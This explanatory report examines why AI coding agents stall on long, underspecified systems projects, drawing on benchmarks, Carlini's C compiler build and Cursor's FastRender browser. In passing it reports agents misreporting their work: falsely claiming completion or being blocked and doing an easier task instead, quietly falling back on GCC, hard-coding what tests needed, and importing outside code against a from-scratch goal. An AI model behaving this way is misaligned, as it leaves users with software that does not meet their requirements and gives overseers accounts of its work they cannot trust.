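# Where long AI coding projects stall: the limits of current models on hard, underspecified systems work

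## Coding agents, systems work and what counts as stalling

A coding agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools for reading files, editing code and executing commands. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are two examples. A programmer describes what the software should do, and the agent works on the project's files until it reports that it has finished, which can take a minute or many hours.

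Systems work means building or speeding up software that other software depends on. It covers compilers, which translate source code into machine instructions, as well as databases, operating-system components and GPU kernels. A GPU kernel is a small program that runs on a graphics processor, and is unrelated to the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system. Agents now complete many programming tasks unaided, but on large systems projects they still tend to stop short of what the programmer required. One small repair can introduce most of the terms needed to describe how this happens.

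### One repair, step by step

*Coding agent fundamentals*, a set of lecture slides from UT Austin, gives an example request to fix a search program that crashes when someone submits an empty query. The request specifies that an empty search should print no results and exit without an error, and that all other searches should work as before, but it doesn't name a file.

A language model only takes in and produces text, in units called tokens (each roughly three-quarters of an English word), so it cannot open a file itself. A program called the harness supplies the tools, feeds back results and controls when the run continues or stops. The harness first sends the model the request and a description of the available tools. The model's reply includes a command in an agreed format, here to search the project for "empty_query". The harness extracts the command, runs the search and adds the output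 to the model's next input. That output includes file names, so the model can request one of the files in its next reply and edit it in the one after. The harness then runs the tests and gives the model the result, perhaps "2 failed, 14 passed", along with the error messages. The model makes a second edit, and the harness runs the tests again. The loop ends when a reply contains only a message to the programmer and no tool request.

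That stopping rule doesn't depend on whether the program works. The UT Austin slides report an experiment in which the software company LangChain changed only the agent's harness, not the model. The agent's score on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks, rose from 52.8 to 66.5. Under the old harness, the agent would write a solution, reread its code, decide it looked fine and stop. The largest part of the gain came from requiring the agent to run its checks before finishing.

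The model also keeps no memory from one call to the next. As the programmer Simon Willison explains in *How coding agents work*, the harness has to resend the whole conversation every time, so the input grows with each file and test log. The input can't exceed the context window, the maximum number of tokens a model can take into account at once. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 has a context window of a million tokens, according to DataNorth AI's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, or roughly 750,000 words. Long runs can outgrow even this, so many harnesses use compaction, which replaces the earlier part of the run with a summary. The model then continues from the summary and can't see anything it leaves out unless the agent looks it up again.

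How a harness handles this limit can decide whether a repair succeeds. In *Same Model, Different Harness*, Lewis (2026) tested one model on 169 repair tasks with a context window of only 20,480 tokens. The model solved 43 tasks with a harness that stopped when the window was full. It solved 72 with a second configuration that interrupted repetitive behaviour and shortened older tool results as space ran out, in one run showing 512 characters of a 26,684-character output. With a window of 262,144 tokens, the two configurations performed similarly. The results show that a score depends on the harness as well as the model, but they don't show how much the shortening contributed, because the second configuration bundled several changes.

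### How a finished run is scored

Researchers compare agents on benchmarks, which are fixed collections of tasks. Each task comes with a verifier, the tests and checks that decide whether a submission counts as correct. In the search example, the agent could run the project's own tests as often as it liked and use the results to correct its code. When the tests are hidden, the agent gets no such feedback and can't fit its code to the particular cases they contain. In *Is Your Long-Horizon Benchmark Really Deep?*, Huang, Hua and colleagues (2026) built tasks in which the agent could see the instructions and the computer it was working on, but not the verifier or the reference solution.

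The usual score is the resolved rate, or pass@1, the share of attempts that pass the whole verifier. It gives no partial credit, so an agent can make real progress for hours and still score zero. If ten tests fail at the start and a patch makes seven of them pass, the task remains unresolved. Lewis tracked both the resolved rate and the share of failing tests repaired, and found that the second can rise with little change in the first. On FeatureBench, where agents add features to existing projects, the modified harness raised the average share of repaired tests from 10.5 to 19.6 percent, while the number of complete solutions went from 2 to 3 out of 183.

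Even on this strict measure, the best models of 2026 are very good at repairing existing software. Claude Fable 5 resolved 95.0 percent of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 issues from real open-source projects, and 80.0 percent of the harder SWE-bench Pro, according to Anthropic documentation cited by R&D World (2026). Anthropic released its successor, Fable 5.2, in November. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the model helped the company's engineers complete software migrations that were otherwise infeasible, and that it took 30 hours to formalise the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, putting it into a form that a computer can check. TechRadar reported in *‘It feels like working with another staff-level engineer’* that the model has also built an operating system from scratch.

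Models score lower on newer benchmarks. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Pigott, 2026) tested seven models on 100 change requests that practising engineers had written for large codebases. Claude Opus 5.5 scored highest with 67.3 percent, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 63.7, including partial credit. On 80 of the tasks, no model earned full marks in all five of its runs. Some of the drop is by design, because Pigott chose the final tasks for their difficulty to current models. The same two models lead Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) with 45.5 and 42.8 percent. Cognition, which sells its own coding agent, attributes the remaining difficulty to user intent that models fail to infer, unstated constraints, and the long-term consequences of a change. Models also fell short outside benchmarks. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and four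 other models real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the group's standard for an employee.

### Long, hard and underspecified

People use "hard" for at least three properties of a task, and a task can have any one of them without the others, so a low score does not show what made the task difficult.

A task is long when it needs many steps that depend on one another. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, which tracks how demanding a task agents can complete, classes a thousand separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. METR's example of a long task is debugging a complex system in which each fix exposes new problems that make sense only to someone who knows what came before. Upgrading an old database server through several versions is similar. Each step may be routine, but the error that follows the second upgrade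 can't be seen until the first one works.

Huang and colleagues turned the idea into a measurement. They separate a task's work, the number of operations it requires, from its depth, the number of turns that must happen in sequence because the agent has to read one output before it can choose the next commands. In symbols, depth is

$$D^* = \min_{\pi} \max_{e \in \mathcal{E}} n_{\pi}(e)$$

Here π is a strategy for choosing commands, and e is one of several possible starting states, which differ in details the agent cannot see in advance, such as file contents, software versions or default settings. The number of turns the strategy needs from that state is n. Depth is therefore the fewest turns that are enough whichever of these states the agent starts in. To estimate it, Huang and colleagues told two models how many turns they had, from 1 up to 80, and recorded the smallest limit at which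 either model passed.

Most of the supposedly long tasks were shallow. Of 296 solved tasks that other groups generated automatically, 94 percent passed within three turns, and in many of them the agent issued every command at the start without reading any output. Huang and colleagues then built 105 deeper tasks, most with six consecutive segments. The best of six models, Claude Sonnet 5.5, passed 47 percent. Its average chance of passing a single segment was 0.88, and the weakest model's was 0.74. Over six segments, these compound to roughly 47 and 16 percent, so a modest difference per segment becomes a threefold difference over the whole task.

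The length of a run is a poor guide to the length of the task. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) points out that repeated failures can stretch a job of twenty operations to eighty. The size of the context window doesn't measure task length either. *The Horizon Gap* (2026) treats the window as a property of the model and the number of sequential decisions as a property of the task. A long task can fit in a small window if the harness discards enough context along the way, at some risk to correctness.

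Here, a task is hard when few of the programs one might write for it would be acceptable, which is narrower than the everyday meaning. For example, a GPU kernel might have to multiply matrices faster than the chip maker's own library, with the same numerical accuracy. The description can be exact and the finished program fairly short, but nearly all of the many correct programs are too slow.

Benchmarks tend to mix the two properties, because longer tasks usually contain more work and more places to go wrong. *Benchmarking the Residual* (2026) therefore argues that a decline in success rate with task length is evidence of how agents will perform in use, but provides little evidence of what causes the decline. Huang and colleagues found that deeper tasks had lower pass rates when they held the amount of work constant. The correlation was −0.31 across 105 solved tasks from benchmarks that people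 had written or reviewed, so most of the variation has other causes.

An underspecified task states the aim but leaves the agent to work out interfaces, affected files or acceptance criteria. For example, "Make the database survive a power cut" does not specify how many seconds of recent writes may be lost, whether start-up may take longer, or whether old data files must still open. Many programs would satisfy that request, but the person who wrote it would accept only some of them. In Pigott's benchmark, the median request was 148 words long and the median reference solution changed 471 lines. A short request is not always incomplete, since the existing code and its conventions can settle a great deal, but the agent has to find them. METR designs its tasks to be self-contained and well specified, and warns that most real work draws on earlier conversations, tacit knowledge and familiarity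 with the codebase. Its results are therefore better evidence about the effect of task length than about the effect of missing specifications.

Writing a C compiler from scratch that can build the Linux kernel is long, hard and underspecified work. It is long because each error must be fixed before the next one becomes visible. It is hard because a single wrong instruction among millions can keep the compiled kernel from booting. It is underspecified because the kernel's source code relies on extensions and behavior of existing compilers that are not in the C standard and that nobody would list in a one-line request.

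### What a stall is

An agent has stalled when it keeps working, or declares itself finished, without getting closer to the stated requirement. Stalls differ from ordinary bugs, crashes and refusals. A bug is a defect in the program, and agents create and repair bugs all the time. *Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,794 runs by seven models from 2025 on command-line tasks. In 71 percent of the successful runs, the agent had recovered from at least one error. In a crash, the harness or the machine breaks down and the run ends. The same study's full design called for 5,040 runs, but the researchers excluded 1,197 that terminated abnormally or never completed because they wanted to study how agents behave. In a refusal, the model declines the task, typically on safety grounds. Artificial Analysis' *AI Coding Agent Benchmarks & Leaderboard* reports such refusals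 separately.

Since "closer" depends on the requirement, the agent's behaviour alone often reveals a stall late or not at all. Zhao and colleagues had another model read the first part of a run and judge whether the run was already lost. This monitor caught 18.2 percent of the lost runs when given only the task's name, and 28.8 percent when given the main requirements. It is just as easy to mistake useful work for a stall. Twenty turns of reading source code improve no test result, but may be exactly what a difficult repair needs.

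Stalls have five observable forms:

- The agent repeats itself, running the same failing command or rereading the same files without making an edit.
- Each repair breaks something that worked before, so that the number of passing tests hovers around one level.
- The agent announces that the work is complete while requirements remain unmet.
- It declares the requirement impossible, or itself blocked, when a way forward exists.
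- It works towards an easier goal in place of the required one, for instance by calling an existing library where the task was to write a replacement.

Simple software can catch the first form. Lewis's harness compared each command and its result with earlier ones. When it found a repeated failure, it prompted the model to change its approach. The last three are harder to catch because the agent's own account of the run may sound reasonable.

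In one run that Zhao and colleagues describe, the agent falsely claimed to be blocked and did an easier task instead. The agent, running a Gemini model, had been asked to create a shared directory at a particular location and set rules for who could use it. It first tried "sudo", a command that grants administrator rights, and got an error that sudo could not be found, which meant only that the program was not installed. The agent then joined two commands so that the second would run only if the first succeeded. The first was to create the directory, and the second was to use sudo to add a user group. The same error came back, which implies that the first command had worked and the directory now existed. The agent still said it lacked permission to create the directory. It created another one in a different place, applied the access rules there, and checked that those rules were correct.

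## Two large builds and where they stopped

The shared-directory task was a small job for one agent. In early 2026, two companies described projects in which many agents worked at once for a week or more. Both published the code, so outsiders could check how far the agents got. Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, used 16 agents to build a C compiler. Wilson Lin, an engineer at Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, used up to 2,000 to build a web browser.

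### Sixteen agents and a C compiler

In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini describes asking Claude Opus 4.6 for a compiler that could build the Linux kernel for several types of processor, didn't depend on other software, and was compatible with GCC, the long-established free compiler. Carlini specified a few parts of the design but not how to build them.

The agents worked for two weeks in nearly 2,000 sessions, and the model usage cost just under $20,000. They wrote a compiler in about 100,000 lines of Rust. It could build a Linux 6.9 kernel that boots on x86, ARM and RISC-V processors. It could also compile large programs such as the PostgreSQL database and the game Doom, and it passed 99 percent of the tests in most compiler test suites.

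To keep the agents from stopping early, Carlini ran Claude Code inside a short script that started a new session whenever the last one ended. One agent accidentally ended its loop by running a command that killed the script. Carlini used the same prompt for every session, instructing the agent to break the problem into small pieces, track its work, choose what to do next and continue until the compiler was perfect. Each session began in a fresh container, an isolated working environment, with no memory of earlier sessions, so Carlini told the agents to keep detailed notes for their successors, and they did. The Shape of Code's *Investigating an LLM generated C compiler* (2026) found a README file in each of the compiler's 32 source directories.

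Sixteen of these loops ran side by side. Each agent worked on its own copy of the code and sent finished changes to a shared copy through Git, the standard tool for tracking versions of a program. Carlini used lock files to stop two agents from doing the same job. An agent starting on "if" statements, for example, would add a file called "parse_if_statement.txt" to a shared folder. If another agent tried to add the same file, Git would reject the second attempt, and that agent had to pick a different job. When the first agent finished, it merged in the others' changes, sent its own to the shared copy and deleted the lock.

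No agent was in charge, and the agents had no other way to communicate. Each usually took what Carlini calls the "next most obvious" problem. This worked well as long as there were plenty of separate problems. At first, each agent could take a different one of the hundreds of failing tests. Once the compiler passed 99 percent of the tests, each agent tried to get a different open-source program to compile.

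### The kernel bug that stopped all sixteen

The Linux kernel has thousands of source files, but they form a single program that either boots or doesn't. Every agent that tried to build it hit the same bug, wrote its own fix, and then overwrote the other agents' changes. The locks didn't help because there was only one visible problem to work on, so sixteen agents got no further than one would have.

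Carlini solved this by using GCC as a reference implementation, a correct compiler to check Claude's against. A new test script compiled most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, with GCC and the rest with Claude's compiler. If the resulting kernel worked, the bug wasn't in the files Claude's compiler had handled. If it failed, the script could recompile some of those files with GCC and try again.

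Suppose Claude's compiler handles 200 files and the kernel doesn't boot. The script then gives 100 of them to GCC. If the kernel boots, the faulty file is one of those 100, and if it still fails, the faulty file is one of the other 100. Halving the number of possible files each time would find a single bad file in eight rounds. Because the files were selected at random, different agents ran into different bugs in different files and could work in parallel again.

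Some bugs appeared only when Claude's compiler built both files in a particular pair. Compiling either file with GCC instead made the bug disappear, so a search for a single bad file would miss it. Carlini's project found these pairs with delta debugging, which removes parts of a failing case until only those needed for the failure remain.

This repair changed the information an agent got from a failed boot, while the model and the number of agents stayed the same. Carlini writes that most of his effort went into this kind of work. He found good test suites, wrote scripts to build open-source programs, and designed new tests to catch mistakes he saw the agents making. He argues that the verifier has to be nearly perfect, or Claude will solve the wrong problem.

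Carlini also had to adapt the tests to the model. Long printouts would fill up the context window, so the tests printed a few lines and put the rest in a log file, with the word ERROR and the reason on the same line so agents could search for it. Agents had no sense of time and would spend hours running tests, so he added a fast option that ran a random 1 or 10 percent of them. Each agent always got the same sample, so it could tell when a change had broken something. The samples differed between agents so that together they covered all the tests.

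According to the README for *Claude's C Compiler*, Claude wrote all the code, while the human wrote test cases but never helped with debugging or commented on code quality. That fairly describes who wrote the compiler, but the agents also relied on test suites written by other people and, for the kernel, on a compiler developed over decades. Nobody has published a run of the same agents without these aids, so it is unknown how much the aids helped.

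### Where the compiler stopped

Near the end of the project, the agents began to break existing features almost every time they added a new one. Carlini set up automatic checks that rejected such changes. But when he tried to remove the compiler's remaining limitations, new features and bug fixes still kept breaking working features, and he concluded that the compiler had nearly reached the limits of the model's abilities.

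His clearest example is from the start of booting a PC. An x86 processor starts in an old 16-bit mode, and the first part of the kernel has to run in that mode. Linux limits this part to 32 KB. Claude's compiler could produce correct 16-bit code only by adding extra bytes that change how the processor reads an instruction, which brought the code to over 60 KB. The agents never got it under the limit, so the finished compiler falls back on GCC for this part, an easier substitute for what the task required. Carlini says that Claude "simply cheats here". The compiler does all the compiling itself on ARM and RISC-V.

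Claude's compiler also produced oversized output elsewhere. *CCC vs GCC* (harshanu.space, 2026) compared the two compilers on the SQLite database. Claude's version took up 4.27 MB, against 1.55 MB for GCC with optimisation turned off. A database program still runs at nearly three times the usual size, but the boot code had a fixed size limit, so oversized output made it unusable.

Carlini also reports that the compiled programs were slow. Even with every optimisation on, they were less efficient than GCC's with every optimisation off. In the SQLite test, a set of 42 database operations took 10.3 seconds with GCC's unoptimised version and 2 hours and 6 minutes with Claude's, 737 times as long. A single query, which looks for rows in one table that have no match in another, accounted for 7,432 seconds of that. Without it, Claude's version took closer to ten times as long as GCC's. Inserting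 100,000 rows took only 1.7 times as long.

On some programs, Claude's compiler kept up with GCC when GCC's optimisation was off. In *Benchmarking Claude C Compiler*, Gnanasekaran tested a simulator of a Turing machine, a simple theoretical computer. The version built with Claude's compiler ran 12 percent faster than GCC's unoptimised version, but GCC's optimised version was 2.76 times as fast as Claude's. In the harshanu.space test, Claude's compiler produced byte-for-byte identical SQLite files with optimisation on and off.

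When the same tester tried to build the kernel, Claude's compiler compiled all 2,844 C files without an error, but the build then failed. The linker, which joins the compiled files together, reported about 40,000 errors, which the tester traced to faulty entries in those files. Carlini had warned that the project's own linker and its assembler, which turns the compiler's output into machine code, were still buggy. He used GCC's versions of both for his demonstration video, which may be why his kernel booted when the tester's build failed.

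### What compiler experts made of it

Chris Lattner, who created LLVM, the other major open-source compiler system, read the code and its history. In *The Claude C Compiler*, Lattner (2026) calls the compiler real progress and a competent textbook implementation, one that a strong team of undergraduates might build early in a project. He was impressed that the agents had kept the parts of a large system consistent. But he saw nothing new in the design, and thinks the model in effect translated large parts of LLVM and GCC into Rust.

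Carlini describes the project as a clean-room implementation, meaning one built without access to existing code. The agents had no internet access, but the model had already learned from existing compilers during training. Lattner doesn't object to that, since he learned from GCC himself. Still, it makes the project weaker evidence about systems with no public example.

Lattner also lists three flaws. He describes the part that generates machine code as a toy and the handling of errors in source code as weak. The third, which he considers the most serious, involves system headers, the files that tell a C program which functions the operating system provides. The agents had hard-coded what their tests needed from these files instead of making the compiler read them properly. Lattner took this as a sign that the compiler wouldn't work well beyond its tests. An early bug report fits his diagnosis.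 Within hours of the release, a user found that the README's "hello world" example didn't compile on fresh copies of two popular versions of Linux, because the compiler couldn't find two standard headers.

John Regehr, whose research group makes tools for testing compilers, tested a similar suspicion. Two of the group's tools, Csmith and YARPGen, generate random C programs and check whether a compiler translates them correctly. An earlier user had reported that Claude's compiler miscompiled 14 of 101 Csmith programs and 5 of 101 YARPGen programs without giving an error. Regehr (2026) ran YARPGen repeatedly, cut each failing program down to a few lines and gave it to OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5.3-Codex, without advising it on the fixes. After 11 fixes, about 200,000 more YARPGen programs and about 200,000 Csmith programs turned up no errors.

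Most of the 11 bugs were basic. Several came from confusing signed numbers, which can be negative, with unsigned ones when converting between 32 and 64 bits. Regehr writes that they are the mistakes of someone who hasn't read the C standard carefully, and that he doesn't think his group ever found one like them in GCC. But only 11 repairs were needed to remove every error the tools could find. He points out that the agents could easily have built a compiler so specialised for its tests that no small set of repairs would have helped. His result is good evidence against the strongest version of Lattner's worry, at least for the kinds of C program the two tools generate. It doesn't resolve the problem with system headers.

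Codex fixed wrong output but did not try to speed up the slow code or shrink the oversized boot code. There seems to be no published rerun of the compiler task with a newer Claude model. The closest later work is a Windows-like kernel. According to *Fable 5 wrote a Windows kernel in 38 minutes*, Claude Fable 5 took the kernel's core from nothing to booting in an emulator in 38 minutes. That is impressive low-level programming, but it doesn't show whether the model could write a compiler that generates boot code small enough to fit into 32 KB.

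### Cursor's browser and the trouble with locks

Wilson Lin's browser, called FastRender, began in November 2025 as a personal side project. His first attempt used a single agent running Claude Opus 4.5. The agent wrote a plan, and Lin kept telling it to continue. *Towards self-driving codebases*, the longer of two accounts Lin published in early 2026, describes how the agent lost track of what it was doing, often announced success when far from finished, and got stuck on complicated details. Later models did better, but one agent would have taken far too long to build a whole browser.

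Lin then tried a group of equal agents. They shared a file that listed who was doing what, and an agent had to lock the file before changing it. Lin reports in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* that twenty agents slowed to the output of two or three because they spent most of their time waiting. Some agents held the lock too long or failed to release it, some crashed while holding it, and others changed the file without locking it. More detailed instructions didn't help.

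Carlini reported no such trouble with the locks his sixteen agents used. This is probably because each lock covered a single task, so agents conflicted only when they tried to take the same one. At Cursor, every agent needed the same file regardless of its task. The two projects also used different models, so this comparison isn't conclusive.

Lin's next version let any agent read the file at any time without waiting, and a change failed only if another agent had altered the file since it was read. This was more reliable, but the agents avoided difficult tasks and made small, safe changes. No agent took responsibility for getting a large feature to work from start to finish. The project stalled for long periods even though the agents kept changing the code.

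So Lin gave the agents different roles. In one design, a planner decided what to build, an executor led the work, workers carried out the tasks, and a judge decided whether to go another round. That solved many of the problems, but each round took as long as its slowest worker, and the plan couldn't change when the agents discovered something unexpected. Lin then merged planning into the executor's job and dropped the judge. The executor now had too much to do. It went to sleep at random, stopped handing out work, did the coding itself, and reported that the work was finished before it was.

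In the final design, a main planner is responsible for the whole project and writes no code. It can hand part of the project to another planner, which can do the same. Workers each take one task, work on their own copy of the code and send back a report with the result and any possible problems or unexpected findings. They have no information about the rest of the system and don't communicate with each other. Lin also tried an agent that checked and merged all the work, but with hundreds of workers it became a bottleneck, so he removed it.

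Even this arrangement ran into a version of Carlini's kernel problem. When Lin required every change to be free of errors, one typo could halt everything, and many agents would rush to fix it and get in each other's way. Carlini had tightened his checks when changes started to break things, but Lin relaxed his, letting agents submit code with small errors on the assumption that another agent would soon fix them. He found that the number of errors stayed low and roughly constant. The system ran for a week without human intervention and peaked at about 1,000 commits (saved changes) per hour.

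### The dispute over whether the browser worked

Lin's first post, on 14 January 2026, included a video of the browser and a link to more than a million lines of code. Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, announced on X that the company had built a browser with GPT-5.2. He said that it "kind of" worked and that its rendering engine, which turns a web page's code into a picture, was written from scratch.

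Two days later, a programmer who goes by embedding-shapes tried to compile it and got 34 errors. *Cursor's latest "browser experiment" implied success without evidence* (embedding-shapes, 2026) reports that none of the last 100 commits compiled cleanly, that Cursor's own automatic checks were failing, and that there were no instructions for building the browser. embedding-shapes acknowledges that Lin had never explicitly claimed that the browser worked, but objects that the video and the phrase about building a browser from scratch gave that impression.

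The test of 100 commits doesn't prove embedding-shapes's suspicion that the browser had never compiled. The project had nearly 30,000 commits, and at its peak rate it produced 100 in six minutes. A long run of broken commits is also expected in a project that allows small errors at all times. Lin conceded in the February post that the code was "perhaps rarely completely clean" and recommended keeping a separate, repaired version for release. Cursor hadn't done that when it published the code, so the criticism was right about what the public could download.

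The latest version did compile soon afterwards. The critic, who posted on Hacker News as embedding-shape, noticed that the names on the final commits had changed and suspected that people, not agents, had made the last repairs. That would not contradict Cursor's claim that the system had run without intervention, which covers the week-long run. Another commenter, in a thread started by lumpa, thought the critics had exaggerated. The commenter reasoned that Cursor had got the browser to build so quickly that it must have had a working version when it made the video.

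By 19 January instructions were available, and Simon Willison followed them to get a working browser window. In *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, which shares its title with Lin's post, Willison (2026) reports that Google's home page and his own site were readable and mostly correct, though a huge plus sign floated near Google's search button. A few days later, Lin showed him the browser loading Wikipedia and CNN, somewhat slowly. JavaScript, the language that makes web pages interactive, was off. Willison (2026) reports in *Wilson Lin on FastRender* that one of the agents had decided to turn it off because the part of the browser that runs it wasn't ready.

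The other half of the dispute was over whether the browser had been built "from scratch". Commenters on Hacker News looked at the list of outside software it used and found QuickJS, a JavaScript engine, and parts of Servo, a browser engine that Mozilla started. Some called FastRender a mere wrapper for Servo. Willison disagreed, because a wrapper for a finished engine wouldn't have made such obvious mistakes on the page. Cursor replied that the project's own JavaScript engine was in development. Lin told Willison that an agent had brought in QuickJS rather than wait for the other agents working on that engine. The agents had also chosen Taffy, a library that handles part of page layout.

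Lin blames his instructions for this, since he had never specified which libraries the agents could not use. In a later run he listed them, and the agents complied. Still, "from scratch" does not accurately describe the browser that Cursor announced.

The browser ran, but it wasn't good software. Oliver Medhurst, a former Mozilla engineer, told The Register in *Cursor shows AI agents capable of shoddy code at scale* that it was impressive that the browser worked at all, but that it was "definitely not a good browser engine". He noted that Servo and another independent browser, Ladybird, do much more with far less code. In *We analyzed the code of Cursor's AI-built browser FastRender* (2026), Software Improvement Group rated the code 1.3 out of 5 for how easy it would be to change, among the worst 5 percent of the systems the company sees. It estimates that a change would take about four times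 as long as in a well-built system. The company sells the tool it used for the rating, but Cursor's own later judgement was similar. In July, Lin wrote in *Agent swarms and the new model economics* that the browser "fell far short of polished software".

### What the two projects have in common

In both projects, adding agents helped only when the work came in separate pieces. One kernel bug occupied all of Carlini's agents, and one typing mistake could occupy a large share of Lin's. Carlini and Lin, rather than their agents, solved these problems by changing how the system divided the work.

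Both also picked a goal that is unusually easy to check. A compiler can be run on public test suites and compared with GCC. Browsers have detailed published standards, which Lin put in the project folder, and his agents could compare a screenshot of a page with an image of how it should look. The results were weakest where these checks helped least, such as in making the browser's code easy to change.

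Neither project had a control group, so it's hard to tell how much any one factor mattered. Lin's July post comes closer to a controlled experiment. He gave an old and a new version of Cursor's harness the same task, with the same models and the same four-hour limit. The agents had to write a version of SQLite in Rust from its 835-page manual, without the original code, its tests or the internet. Lin scored the results with a large set of database queries that the agents didn't know about.

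The new harness addressed several problems Lin had seen when many agents share a codebase. Two planners would sometimes build the same thing in different ways, so he made planners decide how to build things before handing out work and record those decisions in shared documents. When two workers changed the same lines, one tended to overwrite the other's work or abandon its own, so a third agent now resolved these merge conflicts. Files that all the agents edited kept growing, so workers could flag them for another agent to split up. Agents also tended to avoid changing central parts of the code even when necessary, so Lin explicitly allowed them to do so as long as they left a comment explaining why.

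With the new harness, the agents passed between 73 and 85 percent of the queries after four hours, depending on the models. With the old one, the range was 11 to 77 percent. The difference was greatest with the model Grok 4.5:

| Grok 4.5 building SQLite | Old harness | New harness |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Lin paused the run before the two-hour mark | 80 percent of queries passed in four hours |
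| Merge conflicts | more than 70,000 | fewer than 1,000 |
| Conflicts in the most contested file | 7,771 | 47 |
| Separate packages of code | 54, three of them for SQL | 9 |

In its first two hours the old harness also produced 68,000 commits, about 70 times the new one's rate. A high commit count can therefore be a sign of agents getting in each other's way, even when a company reports it as an achievement. The experiment shows that coordination can decide whether a large build succeeds even when the model stays the same. It doesn't show which changes mattered, because the new harness included all of them. It may also overstate the new harness's advantage, since Lin chose a task the old one had already struggled with.

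All of these runs used many agents, so they don't show whether many agents were necessary. The best evidence on that question comes from Cursor's critic embedding-shapes, who was annoyed by the publicity around FastRender and built a browser with one Codex agent in three days. Willison (2026), in *One Human + One Agent = One Browser From Scratch*, reports that it has 20,000 lines of code, displays web pages and uses no outside Rust libraries, although it leaves images and text to the operating system. FastRender had about 1.6 million lines by Willison's count. He had been excited about FastRender as the first real example of something that only a swarm of agents could do. After seeing the smaller browser, he wrote in a Hacker News reply to Imustaskforhelp that he was still waiting for concrete evidence that swarms were worthwhile.

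This comparison isn't fair either, because the smaller browser had a person directing the agent throughout and didn't aim to cover as much of what a browser does. A better test would give one agent and a thousand agents the same goal, instructions and budget, and repeat each run several times. Neither Carlini nor Lin reports repeating a full build under fixed conditions. Both kept adjusting their systems as they watched the agents work, which is a sensible way to get something built but leaves no way to estimate how often a similar project would succeed.

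The stopping points are hard to interpret. Carlini attributes the compiler's remaining faults to the limits of Opus 4.6, and he may be right, since he tried hard to fix them. But the kernel bug had also stopped all sixteen agents, and the same model got past it after he built a better test.

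## Working from an incomplete specification

Other people had already specified in detail what Carlini's compiler and Lin's browser should do. Requests for new software rarely come with that much detail, so the programmer has to work out the rest of the specification as well as implement it.

*Lolbench* (Peng, Wu et al., 2026) distinguishes two sources of difficulty. Perception complexity is the difficulty of working out what has to change in an existing system, given only the users' intent and a high-level design. Implementation complexity is the difficulty of writing changes that work and don't break anything else. A bug report that points to one function may require a tricky repair, but it leaves little doubt about what to change. Replacing a central part of a large system is difficult in both ways.

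### What a design proposal leaves unsaid

Large open-source projects often discuss a major change in a written proposal before accepting the code. *PEP 617* (van Rossum, Galindo Salgado and Nikolaou, 2020) proposed replacing Python's parser, the component that works out the structure of a program's text before Python runs it. The old parser could look only one word or symbol ahead, which ruled out some reasonable code. For example, programmers wanted to put parentheses around the list of files in a statement that opens several at once, so they could spread the list over several lines. The old parser couldn't determine what the opening parenthesis was for (Python Software Foundation, 2020). The new parser would try the possible readings in a fixed order and go back to try the next whenever one failed.

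Parts of the proposal are very precise. It defines the notation for grammar rules symbol by symbol and lists the desired pieces of software. It also gives a migration plan, in which Python 3.9 would include both parsers, with a command-line flag and an environment variable for switching between them, and Python 3.10 would drop the old one.

However, they don't name the flag or the variable, list the files that have to change, or explain how to build and test a version of Python with two parsers. Those decisions are in the code, which Galindo Salgado (2020) added to Python with van Rossum and Nikolaou as co-authors. The change, *PEP 617 implementation*, affects 91 files and adds 27,057 lines. The flag became "-X oldparser" and the variable PYTHONOLDPARSER, and the project's automatic checks began running the test suite once with each parser. According to the message announcing *PEP 617*, the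 authors had been working on the parser since the previous autumn and already had code they wanted to add, so they could leave out these details because they had already settled them.

The code departs from the proposal in one place. The migration plan was to keep Python's grammar within the old parser's limits until that parser was removed, but the new grammar file already contains a rule for the parenthesised list of files. Someone working from the proposal alone could reasonably have left that rule out.

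PEP 617 is one of the tasks in LoLBench, a benchmark by Peng and colleagues, who edited the text before giving it to agents. They added the names of some interfaces, including a setting that shows which parser is active, but left the flag and the variable unnamed. They also removed the validation section because it might have given away the hidden tests. That section describes compiling Python's whole standard library with both parsers and comparing the results, much as Carlini used GCC to check Claude's compiler. An agent could still do this, since the code it receives includes the old parser, but it would have to think of the idea itself.

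### One hundred proposals

LoLBench has 100 such tasks from 29 software systems, including Python, Java's OpenJDK and Kubernetes, which manages programs across many servers. The agent gets the proposal and the code as it was before the change, with no internet access and nobody to ask. The average proposal is about 5,000 words, and the average system has 2.4 million lines of code. The developers who carried out the proposals changed about 5,500 lines in 65 files on average. Only 7.3 percent of the classes they changed (units of code that group data with the functions that use it) appear by name in the proposals, compared with 38.7 percent in FeatureBench.

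Each task's verifier includes two kinds of test. New-behaviour tests, which Peng and colleagues call fail-to-pass, fail on the old code and pass with the developers' solution. For PEP 617, one of these tests might check that a user can switch parsers. Regression tests, or pass-to-pass tests, pass both before and after the developers' change, so they catch solutions that break existing features.

The new-behaviour tests use only the software's public interfaces, so a solution can pass even if its internal structure differs from the developers'. Peng and colleagues checked how strict the tests were by making 1,688 faulty versions of the developers' solutions, each violating part of a proposal. The original tests caught 61 percent of them, and adding 754 tests raised that to 96 percent.

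Peng and colleagues combined six models with five harnesses to make 28 agents, leaving out two unavailable combinations. Each agent had one attempt of up to six hours at each task. The two best agents each resolved 14 percent of the tasks. Both ran Claude Opus 5, one in Claude Code (at about $15 per attempt) and the other in a simpler harness called mini-SWE-agent. The median agent resolved 2 percent.

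The agent in Claude Code also passed 52.7 percent of all the new-behaviour tests, so it often got part of the way. By a stricter measure of partial progress, it passed every test for 26.3 percent of the proposals' sections. It also failed 27 percent of the regression tests, but this figure may overstate how many existing features it broke, because one solution that fails to compile can fail many tests at once.

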